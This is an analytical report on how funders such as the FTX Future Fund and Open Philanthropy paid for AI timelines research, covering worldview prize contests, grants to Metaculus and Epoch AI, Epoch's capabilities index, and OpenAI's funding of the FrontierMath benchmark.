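In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered money to anyone who could change its beliefs about AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, published his own probabilities and how far a new argument would have to shift them to win a prize.

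| Question | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

He defined AGI as AI that would transform the world as much as computer programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. He described the probabilities as fair betting odds.

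Bayes' theorem gives the strength of evidence each prize required. To move from 20% to 45%, Beckstead would have needed evidence about 3.3 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2043 as if it does not. To reach 75%, he would have needed evidence 12 times as likely. Cotra, a leading timelines researcher, had just raised her estimate for 2036 from 15% to 35% over two years, which corresponds to a factor of about three. The fund was therefore offering $500,000 for an update about as large as hers.

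Beckstead wrote that learning the fund was wrong about AI "would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". He said AI might be a "misguided sideshow", it might deserve even more of the budget, or the fund might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. He rewarded only large changes in the fund's views because they would affect its work more clearly and be easier to recognise.

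Of the documents in these cases, this one comes closest to a published decision value. It names the beliefs that matter, roughly how far they must move before spending changes, how much money is involved and what the fund would pay for the information. Beckstead did not estimate how much more good the money would do if spending changed, or how likely each change was. But the prize could be worth paying even if the improvement was small. Suppose a winning argument redirected $200 million. A $500,000 prize would be worthwhile if the money did 0.25% more good in its new use, and a $1.5 million prize if it did 0.75% more.

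The fund also avoided most of the risk of paying for research that changed no decision, because it would pay the largest sums only for research that had changed its beliefs. If no research did, it still promised at least six prizes totaling $195,000. It offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions or for the best critique of its position. People who agreed with Beckstead could win only the smaller prizes, and he acknowledged that this gave entrants a reason to hold different views.

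A funder that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Beckstead therefore arranged for superforecasters chosen by the forecasting company Good Judgment to review some entries. If they thought the fund had wrongly refused an entry one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000.

The prize also shows that Open Philanthropy's timelines research informed another funder's budget. Beckstead based his 20% estimate partly on Open Philanthropy's reports, including Cotra's and an earlier one by Davidson that gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036.

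The prize ended early when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) described spending two weeks on research for an entry and planning to spend five more. Another entrant, Marius Hobbhahn, identified the main error in Cotra's model in an essay posted on November 16, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued for shorter timelines than biological anchors implied, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress, and criticised Cotra for using single values for highly uncertain inputs.

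### Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy (2022) promised in November to replace the Future Fund's contest so that entrants' work would not go to waste. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) launched the replacement the following March, with $225,000 for six essays, less than half of a single $500,000 Future Fund prize. Entrants could address the probability of AGI by 2043, or of catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070.

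The rules of Open Philanthropy's (2023) contest set no thresholds and promised no change in spending. Open Philanthropy planned to base 67% of the decision on how far an essay changed the judges' beliefs and 33% on how well it clarified concepts. An essay could also inform a judge by changing the shape of a probability distribution or by finding a crux, a question whose answer would bring people who disagree closer together. These criteria are broader than the Future Fund's and harder to connect to a grant.

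The judges, an anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy staff, disagreed widely before they read any essays. Their probabilities for AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, the same two thresholds at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Their probabilities of catastrophe ran from about 5% to 50%, a wider range than the one between the fund's thresholds. If Beckstead was right that differences of this size should redirect spending, the choice of whose estimate to use mattered as much to Open Philanthropy's grants as a prize-winning essay could.

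Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed the six winners.

| Prize | Author | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | *AGI and the EMH* |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* |
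| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* |

Halperin and his co-authors argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Bates's essay had begun as an entry for the Future Fund prize, so some work done for that prize was used in the contest that replaced it. Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 award to FRI for a tournament on existential risk, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its AI worldview.

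Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the winners and the $225,000 payment but does not report any change in anyone's probabilities. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and sometimes rewarded clear arguments they rejected. He added that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. The contest may still have changed some judges' beliefs, but outsiders cannot tell whose beliefs changed, by how much, or how that affected grants.

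A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a 2025 discussion, complained that the contest had predictably given all its money to essays arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, although AI then advanced faster than Open Philanthropy had expected. The titles of at least five of the six essays fit that description. The 135 submissions may have leaned the same way, so this need not show bias. But the panel's estimates left plenty of room to argue for shorter timelines or higher risk, and Hobbhahn's essay shows that good arguments for shorter timelines existed.

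### The cost of predicting when people could be solving

The EA Forum's list of entries, *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, includes an essay by a user called Emrik that questions the whole exercise. Emrik argues that a large prize for one kind of work pulls people away from work they think is more important. Emrik considers this especially harmful in a young field like AI alignment, where no authority can say which approach will succeed and progress depends on people following their own judgment. Emrik also thinks that solving problems teaches people more about the future than forecasting teaches them about solutions, and that the choice between alignment methods may depend mostly on whether each one is technically plausible, regardless of when AGI arrives.

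If the average entry to Open Philanthropy's contest took four weeks, the 135 entries took more than ten years of work in total, for $225,000 in prizes. How much AI safety work this displaced depends on what the entrants would have done otherwise, and some of them would not have worked on safety.

Another user replied that the information could be very valuable to the Future Fund, which might have moved almost entirely into AI if an entrant had convinced it that the danger was very high. Emrik agreed that the facts of a particular case would probably outweigh these general arguments. The reply is strongest where a funder has said what it would change, as Beckstead did, and gives less support to Open Philanthropy's contest.

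### Whether timelines changed the grants

Yudkowsky believes that Open Philanthropy's timelines research made its grants worse. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Cotra's 30-year median and a colleague's estimate of roughly 5% for AI catastrophe had controlled its funding before ChatGPT. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI should expect them to judge its applications on roughly those views. He asked anyone with contrary evidence to come forward.

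One commenter wrote that many Open Philanthropy staff had put extra effort into scenarios with short timelines and high risk because they thought it was easier to make a difference there. The commenter had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines under 30 years and a risk above 10%, but found this hard to measure. Another commenter wrote that the organisation had deliberately acted on the possibility of powerful AI within 20 years.

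Such a policy is consistent with a late median. Suppose a quick project does 10 units of good if AI arrives by 2036 and 2 if it arrives later, while a slow project does 2 and 4 units respectively. The quick project is better whenever the chance of AI by 2036 is above 20%. At Cotra's 2020 estimate of 15%, the slow project has the higher expected value, 3.7 against 3.2. At her 2022 estimate of 35%, the quick project does, 4.8 against 3.3. Both estimates make AI more likely to arrive after 2036 than before, so Cotra's revision could change a funder's grants even if the funder never believed that AI would probably come soon.

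Views other than Cotra's report also influenced Open Philanthropy. In 2017 eight people, many of them well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, drew probability curves for when AGI would arrive. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. A participant in the debates about timelines recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI earlier than Cotra's report estimated. If so, some grants probably reflected staff members' own shorter timelines more than the report's published median.

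In 2024 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that AI timelines research had shifted more altruistic money in the preceding few years than any other research. The commenter mentioned no grants or sums, and the claim also covers donors and researchers outside the large foundations. The research may well have influenced donations, because a belief that AI is coming soon affects nearly every other choice a donor concerned about it makes. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in the same years and shortened timelines among people who had never read a forecast.

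The AI Impacts surveys help separate the effect of Open Philanthropy's own research from that of visible AI progress. The reported 50% date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, slightly more than the roughly ten years by which Cotra's median moved in 2022. By late 2023, visible progress would probably have persuaded Open Philanthropy to expect AI sooner even without its own research. Cotra had revised her estimate before the Future Fund launched its prize in September 2022, so her work may have put the organisation about a year ahead. The value of that lead depends on what the organisation funded differently in the meantime.

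Davidson's work might have provided a longer lead. A colleague who helped with the engineering confirmed that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering reviewers and testing the results. Open Philanthropy's staff could use the model during that year, but other funders could not until about two months after ChatGPT came out.

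## Metaculus: grants for a public forecasting platform

Open Philanthropy has given Metaculus about $11.9 million since 2019, nearly eight times what it gave AI Impacts. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, started the site with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Users can revise their forecasts at any time, so a funder can follow opinion between AI Impacts surveys.

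### How the platform works

Any registered user can propose a question. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them to clarify the resolution criteria, the rules that decide which answer was right. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, because two people who read them differently are forecasting different things. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?" A better one asks what score the country will get in a named freedom index in 2050.

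Users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a probability distribution for a date or quantity. Once the outcome is known, an administrator resolves the question. The administrator marks a question ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the question itself was faulty. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score. For the few questions it expects to matter most, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more named people to decide the outcome.

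The community forecast is the median of users' current forecasts, with recent ones weighted more heavily. In an example from Metaculus, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60% on the first day, so the community forecast is 70%. Cedar joins the next day at 20%, and the median drops to 60%. It would still be 60% if Cedar said 1%, so one extreme user has limited influence. Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a forecast that gave more weight to users with good records. On questions resolved in 2021, this weighted forecast had a Brier score (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the simple median.

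Metaculus scores users with a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability they really believe. A rule that simply awarded the probability given to the correct answer would not be proper. Someone who believed 80% would expect 0.68 points for saying 80% and 0.80 for saying 100%, so exaggeration would pay. Metaculus uses a logarithm instead. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the user gave to what actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies it to a forecaster who believes 80%:

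- Reporting 80%: 0.8 × 67.8 − 0.2 × 132.2 = 27.8
- Reporting 90%: 0.8 × 84.8 − 0.2 × 232.2 = 21.4

Forecasters do best under the scoring rule by reporting what they believe, but the rule does not ensure that anyone spends time on a question, and forecasters get no reward until the outcome is known. Both limits matter most for long-range questions about AI.

### The grants and the reasons for them

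| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | Forecasts about machine learning |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Forecasting platform and services |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Forecasting platform |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Forecasting platform |
| Undated | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people |

Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* records the 2019 payment, a contract recommended by the outside adviser Carl Shulman. In March 2021, Open Philanthropy also signed two contracts with the prediction-market company Hypermind. One was the $121,124 contract for a joint tournament with Metaculus. The other paid $147,180 for forecasts on AI development, according to Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*. Metaculus also received a smaller amount from Effective Altruism Funds, whose grants totaled over $300,000 by August 2022,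 according to an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry edited by brook.

Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* justifies the 2022 grant as giving Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others "improved tools for effective planning", with "extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens" as examples. This justification spans several programmes, but it differs from the argument for timelines research because most Metaculus forecasts are useful to only one programme. A forecast of AI test scores, for example, does little for vaccine planning. An alignment programme and a pandemic programme share the website, scoring system and forecasters, but each needs its own questions, written by someone who knows which decision is pending.

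The platform's value therefore depends on how many such decisions its forecasts improve. The three platform grants total $11.25 million. If the funder would otherwise have added that money to its other grants, then to break even the forecasts would have to make $112.5 million of those grants 10% more effective, or $1.1 billion of them 1% more effective. That is possible for a platform that serves many organisations. The published grant texts include no example of a plan or grant that a Metaculus forecast had improved.

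Open Philanthropy changed its reasoning slightly in later years. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* drops the planning tools and gives the aim as more accurate forecasts on AI and biosecurity, which are meant to lead to better decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* adds that Metaculus has a strong track record and runs tournaments for organisations. The renewals suggest that staff were satisfied with the results, but a track record of accurate forecasts doesn't show that the platform improved planning, which was the purpose of the first grant.

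### The AI progress tournament

Open Philanthropy checked the accuracy of one set of forecasts it had paid for. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) reviewed the Metaculus half of the tournament, which ran in parallel on Hypermind. He analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He stressed that the conclusions were his own and that nobody had thoroughly vetted them.

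The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over the whole range would score zero, and about 70% of the forecasts did better than that. The cash prizes did not produce unusually good forecasts, though the questions may have been harder than usual.

Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because forecasters' errors cancelled out. They underestimated progress on AI test scores and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers.

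Several questions also had little to do with AI. The hardware questions included the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists use mostly for simulations, and some of the top machines lack the graphics chips that developers use to train AI. Counts of new papers over six months may follow conference deadlines more than the growth of a field. Questions like these are attractive because anyone can look up the answer, but important questions can be harder to resolve. When the consultancy Arb Research compiled the *Long list of AI questions* for Open Philanthropy, it found some important questions impossible to resolve with reasonable effort. It also thought that fewer of its questions would suit Metaculus than a site with looser rules.

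Prieto compared the tournament with Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020 that a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts had answered. Their average log score on numerical questions was 1.766, much better than the tournament's. Only 11 such questions had resolved, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that a funder might get better forecasts by choosing forecasters than by offering prizes to the public. More forecasters probably would not have helped the tournament, since its scores did not improve with the number of forecasters per question, which ranged from about 25 to 100.

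### Tournaments between people and language models

Open Philanthropy's $532,400 grant, made through a request for proposals on testing AI agents, paid for Metaculus to compare language models with human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI systems on Metaculus were still less accurate than professional forecasters but nearly as accurate as the community forecast. By July 2026 the gap with the professionals was small. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated from Metaculus data and estimated a score of about 31 for the best AI systems, on a scale where top professionals scored 36.

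On September 5, 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One season is a small sample, but the result fits the trend.

These comparisons could help a funder decide whether to keep subsidising a human crowd. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that forecasts as good as those of top humans used to be slow and inconvenient to get. A team of superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, and sites like Metaculus covered only a small number of questions of general interest. A funder can now put its own question to an AI forecaster. Metaculus offers one, Autocast, which Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, tried out with the company's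 director of product. If funders used such tools instead of the crowd, the platform would be worth funding mainly for its resolved questions and scoring, because someone has to check how accurate the AI forecasts are.

### What one question offers a funder

One of the site's most cited questions is about when AGI will arrive. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets out a version that is settled when a single AI system passes four tests. The system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation. It must also score at least 600 on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, do well on a set of language puzzles, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with limited practice. In February 2021 the forecast was 2036, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021). A companion question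 has stricter criteria for a "general AI system".

| Reading | Median date, weakly general AI | Median date, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2025 | October 21, 2027 | July 2032 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | April 19, 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 23, 2028 | October 2032 |
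| Metaculus, about September 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even though AI systems improved quickly, including at forecasting. The arithmetic suggests that the forecasters expected progress to speed up, although a funder might conclude that they expected it to slow.

In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by January 9, 2026, and a 50% chance that it would arrive by April 19, 2027. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the chance of arrival by late July 2026 was about 36%. The system did not arrive by then, and with no other news, ruling out those earlier dates would have moved the median to around the middle of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, so the forecasters apparently took the year's events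 as a sign of faster progress.

The resolution criteria add to the confusion. Metaculus administrators interpret the Turing test strictly, requiring well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. Somebody has to organise such a test before the question can resolve, so a system could be capable enough years before anyone proves it. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the median for general AI moved four months earlier.

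A funder making two-year grants in 2026 might want to know how likely weakly general AI is to arrive before the money runs out. Spreading the probability evenly between the published dates, as before, gives about 53% for the August 2025 reading, 50% for June 2026 and 62% for September 2026. The median moved by more than a year and then back by almost as much, but this probability stayed within a 12-point range. In the hypothetical choice between two portfolios, the short-timelines portfolio was better when the probability of short timelines was above 42%, so if "short" means within two years, all three readings favor it.

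The earlier change in the median, from 2036 in 2021 to 2027 in early 2025, was large enough to affect a funder's plans. A ten-year training programme that started in 2021 would have finished before the median date, and one that started in 2025 would have finished more than seven years after it. By 2025, however, a funder could have learned much the same from using ChatGPT. A funder also can't learn from the question how such a system would affect the world, since a machine could pass all four tests without causing harm or economic change.

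### Lifland's criticism and the replies

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on AI timelines with Kokotajlo, criticised the platform grants in 2024 as part of a wider case against funding forecasting. He thought that Metaculus and INFER, a platform that collects forecasts for US policymakers, had little publicly visible impact for the money Open Philanthropy had spent. He judged them by their usefulness to important decision-makers, user activity and the quality of the reasoning that users posted. That reasoning was uneven in October 2025, when the "key factors" that users had listed under the weakly general AI question included both delays in connecting data centres to the power grid and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

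Lifland was harsher about the AI tournament. He wrote that it had attracted few forecasters and had not been fun to take part in. Prieto's figure of 25 to 100 forecasters per question supports the first point, since the weakly general AI question has attracted about 1,800. Lifland also guessed that the tournament had significantly improved almost no important decisions, and Open Philanthropy's published review did not mention any decision that it had informed. He had spent more hours on Metaculus and a similar site than he approved of on reflection, and he doubted that the platforms were worth more than what their users would otherwise have done with their time.

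Decision-makers may use the forecasts in private, though Lifland had considered this and was sceptical. A commenter replying to him thought that policymakers' questions are usually far more boring than those on public sites and should probably stay confidential. If so, the absence of public evidence proves little. But this argument supports forecasting for decision-makers more than it supports a public platform. Gaia (2022), in *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good*, announced the largest grant on the opposite premise, that everyone can benefit from the results. Another commenter asked who reads INFER's reports, whether senior officials trust its staff, and whether its question writers understand the policy options. The answers would settle much of the dispute, but forecasters on the site cannot see them.

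The commenter who wanted confidential questions still saw enjoyable public sites as a good way to find skilled forecasters, whom others can then hire for serious work. Metaculus offers organisations the services of professional forecasters, and it needed strong human forecasters for its comparisons with AI. The benefit depends on what these forecasters go on to do, and shrinks as AI systems catch up with them.

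Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the platform's users much more favorably than Lifland did, listing policymakers, researchers, journalists and companies. As evidence of accuracy, it reports that the community forecast beat 99.5% of entrants in a 2023 forecasting contest and outperformed experts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention early in the COVID-19 pandemic. These are strong results on short-range questions. Its evidence that the AGI forecast has influence is a set of news articles that cite the forecast.

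Researchers also use Metaculus forecasts. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares Metaculus probabilities with those of experts and AI systems. The grants paid for the public, comparable forecasts that this requires.

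## Epoch AI: grants for data on AI progress

Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since 2022, four times what it has given Metaculus. Epoch supplies data that other people use in their forecasts and plans, and rarely asks anyone to estimate a probability.

Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, started the organization in April 2022 with several other researchers, including Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn, who criticized Cotra's model. In its first year, Epoch said it wanted to improve governance by gathering information about when new developments would arrive and what could be used to influence AI progress. By 2025, Sevilla described the mission more neutrally, as improving society's understanding of where AI is heading.

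### Databases, projections and tests

Epoch began with a database of AI models and the computing power used to train them. Cotra's biological anchors report had relied on trends in such data before Epoch existed. Epoch now also tracks AI chips and large data centres, whose size and completion dates it estimates from satellite images and building permits. Construction takes time, so these records give an early sign of how much computing power developers will have. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla argued that without such work a few people inside AI companies would hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers would get a limited and delayed view.

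For a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch projected the computing power, electricity and data that developers would need to continue current trends to 2030, and judged that they could probably meet each of these needs. Epoch also built an economic model in which AI raises output and the gains pay for more AI. The model still needs calibrating with real data.

Epoch also tests AI models itself and writes new tests. The best known is FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems by mathematicians. Epoch AI (2026) reports that in 2025 it had 21 full-time staff, spent $5 million and published over a hundred items, mostly short analyses and newsletter issues.

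### How Epoch found that progress had sped up

Developers usually report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so no single one tracks progress for many years. In October 2025 Epoch released a measure that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Each model needs scores on at least four of them.

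The method resembles the one behind IQ tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index that covers only mathematics:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. A computer picks the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed results.

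This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, and model B takes only the hard one and scores 45%. If a is 1 for both tests, B's ability is about 1.2 units above A's, and B's expected score on the easy test is about 97%. Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

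These are some of the models that held the highest score when they came out:

| Model | Release | Index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1–116.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7–129.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

Epoch fits a line to the best scores and allows it to bend once. If τ is the date of the bend, c the score on that date, and b₁ and b₂ the points gained per year before and after it, the line is:

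y(t) = c + b₁(t − τ) before τ, and y(t) = c + b₂(t − τ) after τ

The best fit has the bend in April 2024. Epoch AI estimates a slope of about 8 before the bend (b₁) and about 15 after it (b₂). The ratio is about 1.9, which *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports as a 90% acceleration.

The table shows a similar speedup. The best score rose by about 8 points a year between GLaM and GPT-4 Turbo, and by almost 17 a year between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 3 Pro. But the first rate depends heavily on GLaM. If GLaM's true score was at the bottom of its range, the best score was already rising by 16 points a year and hardly sped up. If it was at the top, the earlier rate was below 5 and the pace more than tripled. Epoch's fit uses many more models, so it depends less on any one of them, but Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023. Starting the comparison in 2023 doesn't help much,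 because GPT-4 was such a large jump that the best score rose by only 1.5 points in the following 13 months.

In April 2026 Epoch checked the result in a different way. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each of four measures of AI ability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It then compared how well the curves predicted scores over the next six months. On three of the measures the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had little early data for it. The three measures that showed acceleration lean towards programming and mathematics,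 where computers can check answers automatically. Developers can therefore train models intensively in those fields, and other abilities may have improved more slowly.

The estimate has held up since Epoch AI's original data ended in December 2025. The organization's later figures show the best score rising another 7.4 points by June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year.

A forum post, *General capability*, makes a more basic criticism by comparing the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain as a rise from 115 to 130. The spacing of scores depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, so the index may rise twice as fast without AI itself improving twice as fast. METR's measure of task length also began to grow faster in 2024, but the speedup was 40% and came in October. This is better evidence that progress sped up than of how much it did.

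The acceleration alone is of little use to a funder. No score on the index corresponds to AGI or to a dangerous ability, so nobody can convert a faster rise directly into a date. The finding also came at least 20 months after the acceleration began, because detecting a change in slope requires enough later data. By then, anyone who had used a reasoning model could have guessed that something had changed. The measured rate is more useful as an input to a timelines model, which needs a number that impressions cannot provide.

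### Grants from the AI programme

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| February 2025 | $4,132,488 over two years | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
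| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

Epoch dates the fourth grant to April 2024. The table uses February 2025, the award date that Good Ventures records.

Open Philanthropy gave only brief reasons for its grants to Epoch. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes a group that investigates trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of transformative AI. For the $188,558 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote only that the money would support Epoch's "worldview investigations" related to AI and that it followed the 2022 grant. The April 2023 text, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, says the grant was for studying trends to help forecast advanced AI, the same purpose given for the two-year grant of 2025. None of these texts mentions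 a decision that Epoch's data should inform.

Open Philanthropy had a separate forecasting programme, but it made its first five grants to Epoch through its programme on risks from advanced AI. Epoch was therefore competing for money with safety research and policy work, which is harder than competing with other forecasters. The same list of grants includes $5,423,018 for an AI governance initiative at Oxford and $2,995,207 for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Open Philanthropy did not publish a comparison, but the staff who kept renewing Epoch's funding presumably thought that data on AI progress was worth as much as more work of that kind.

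In 2025, the AI programme also gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $3.6 million for research on AI trends and impacts. This grant and Epoch's two-year grant came to about $7.7 million. Funding two groups to do similar work can make sense when a single figure matters a great deal, as the rate of algorithmic progress did in Cotra's model.

### Who used the data, and for what

Sevilla justifies Epoch's work by arguing that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average, though he accepts that he will disagree with some of those decisions. Epoch therefore prefers partners who make important choices about AI, especially governments, and doesn't recommend policies itself.

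For its 2025 impact report, Epoch asked users of its work what they had done with it and published some of the replies. These are testimonials, so less flattering replies may be missing, but a few are specific.

Luke Muehlhauser, who by then managed AI governance and policy grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote that AI timelines are "a key crux" for its AI grantmaking strategy. His team was updating its timelines analysis and had often taken parameter values from Epoch's reports. This is the clearest statement by any funder in these cases that a grantee's research informs the funder's own grants. Epoch's figures can change timeline estimates, as they did in Davidson's model, but Muehlhauser did not name a grant that Coefficient Giving made, cut or refused as a result.

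Eli Lifland, who had doubted that the Metaculus grants were worth the money, used Epoch's capabilities index to set the rate of software progress in a new timelines model. Any effect this has on decisions depends on who acts on his forecast. According to Globaia, METR has also used a version of the index that Anthropic maintains to assess how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, came closer to describing a decision. The method behind the index was developed jointly by his company and Epoch, and his company uses it to understand its unreleased models. He wrote that this "supports a wide variety of decision-making" but gave no example. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German policy group, used Epoch's database of computing clusters to compare Germany's computing capacity with other countries'. His report informed conversations with senior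 policymakers, but that falls short of a change in policy.

Epoch's work with governments is harder to judge because much of its advice is private. It has worked repeatedly for the UK's technology ministry, advised the EU AI Office and briefed members of the US Congress. Its data are clearly relevant to setting the threshold in regulation that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. As training runs grow, more developers exceed the threshold, and a regulator who wants to cover only the largest has to raise it. An estimate of how many developers a threshold will cover could affect where the regulator sets it. Epoch gives this as an example of what it might publish, not as a case where a government changed its threshold.

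Paying clients are better evidence that Epoch's work is useful than readers are, because they have a reason to ask whether it is worth the price. Sentinel Bio, a funder that works on pandemic risks, paid Epoch $80,000 in 2024 for data on AI models that work with biological sequences, and another $85,000 a year later. Both were narrow purchases about one hazard, made by a funder with its own plans, and together they came to about 2% of what Open Philanthropy gave Epoch in April 2025. Epoch gives such clients a short private report on their questions and publishes the data. Investment firms such as Bridgewater and Sequoia also pay, but their decisions are mostly about making money.

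### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems under strict secrecy rules, and many people believed no AI company would see them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

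A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wider attention to the funding in early 2025. It reported that contributors had not known who was paying, and relayed a second-hand claim that OpenAI could see the problems and answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later confirmed most of this. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all but 50 that Epoch was still finalising.

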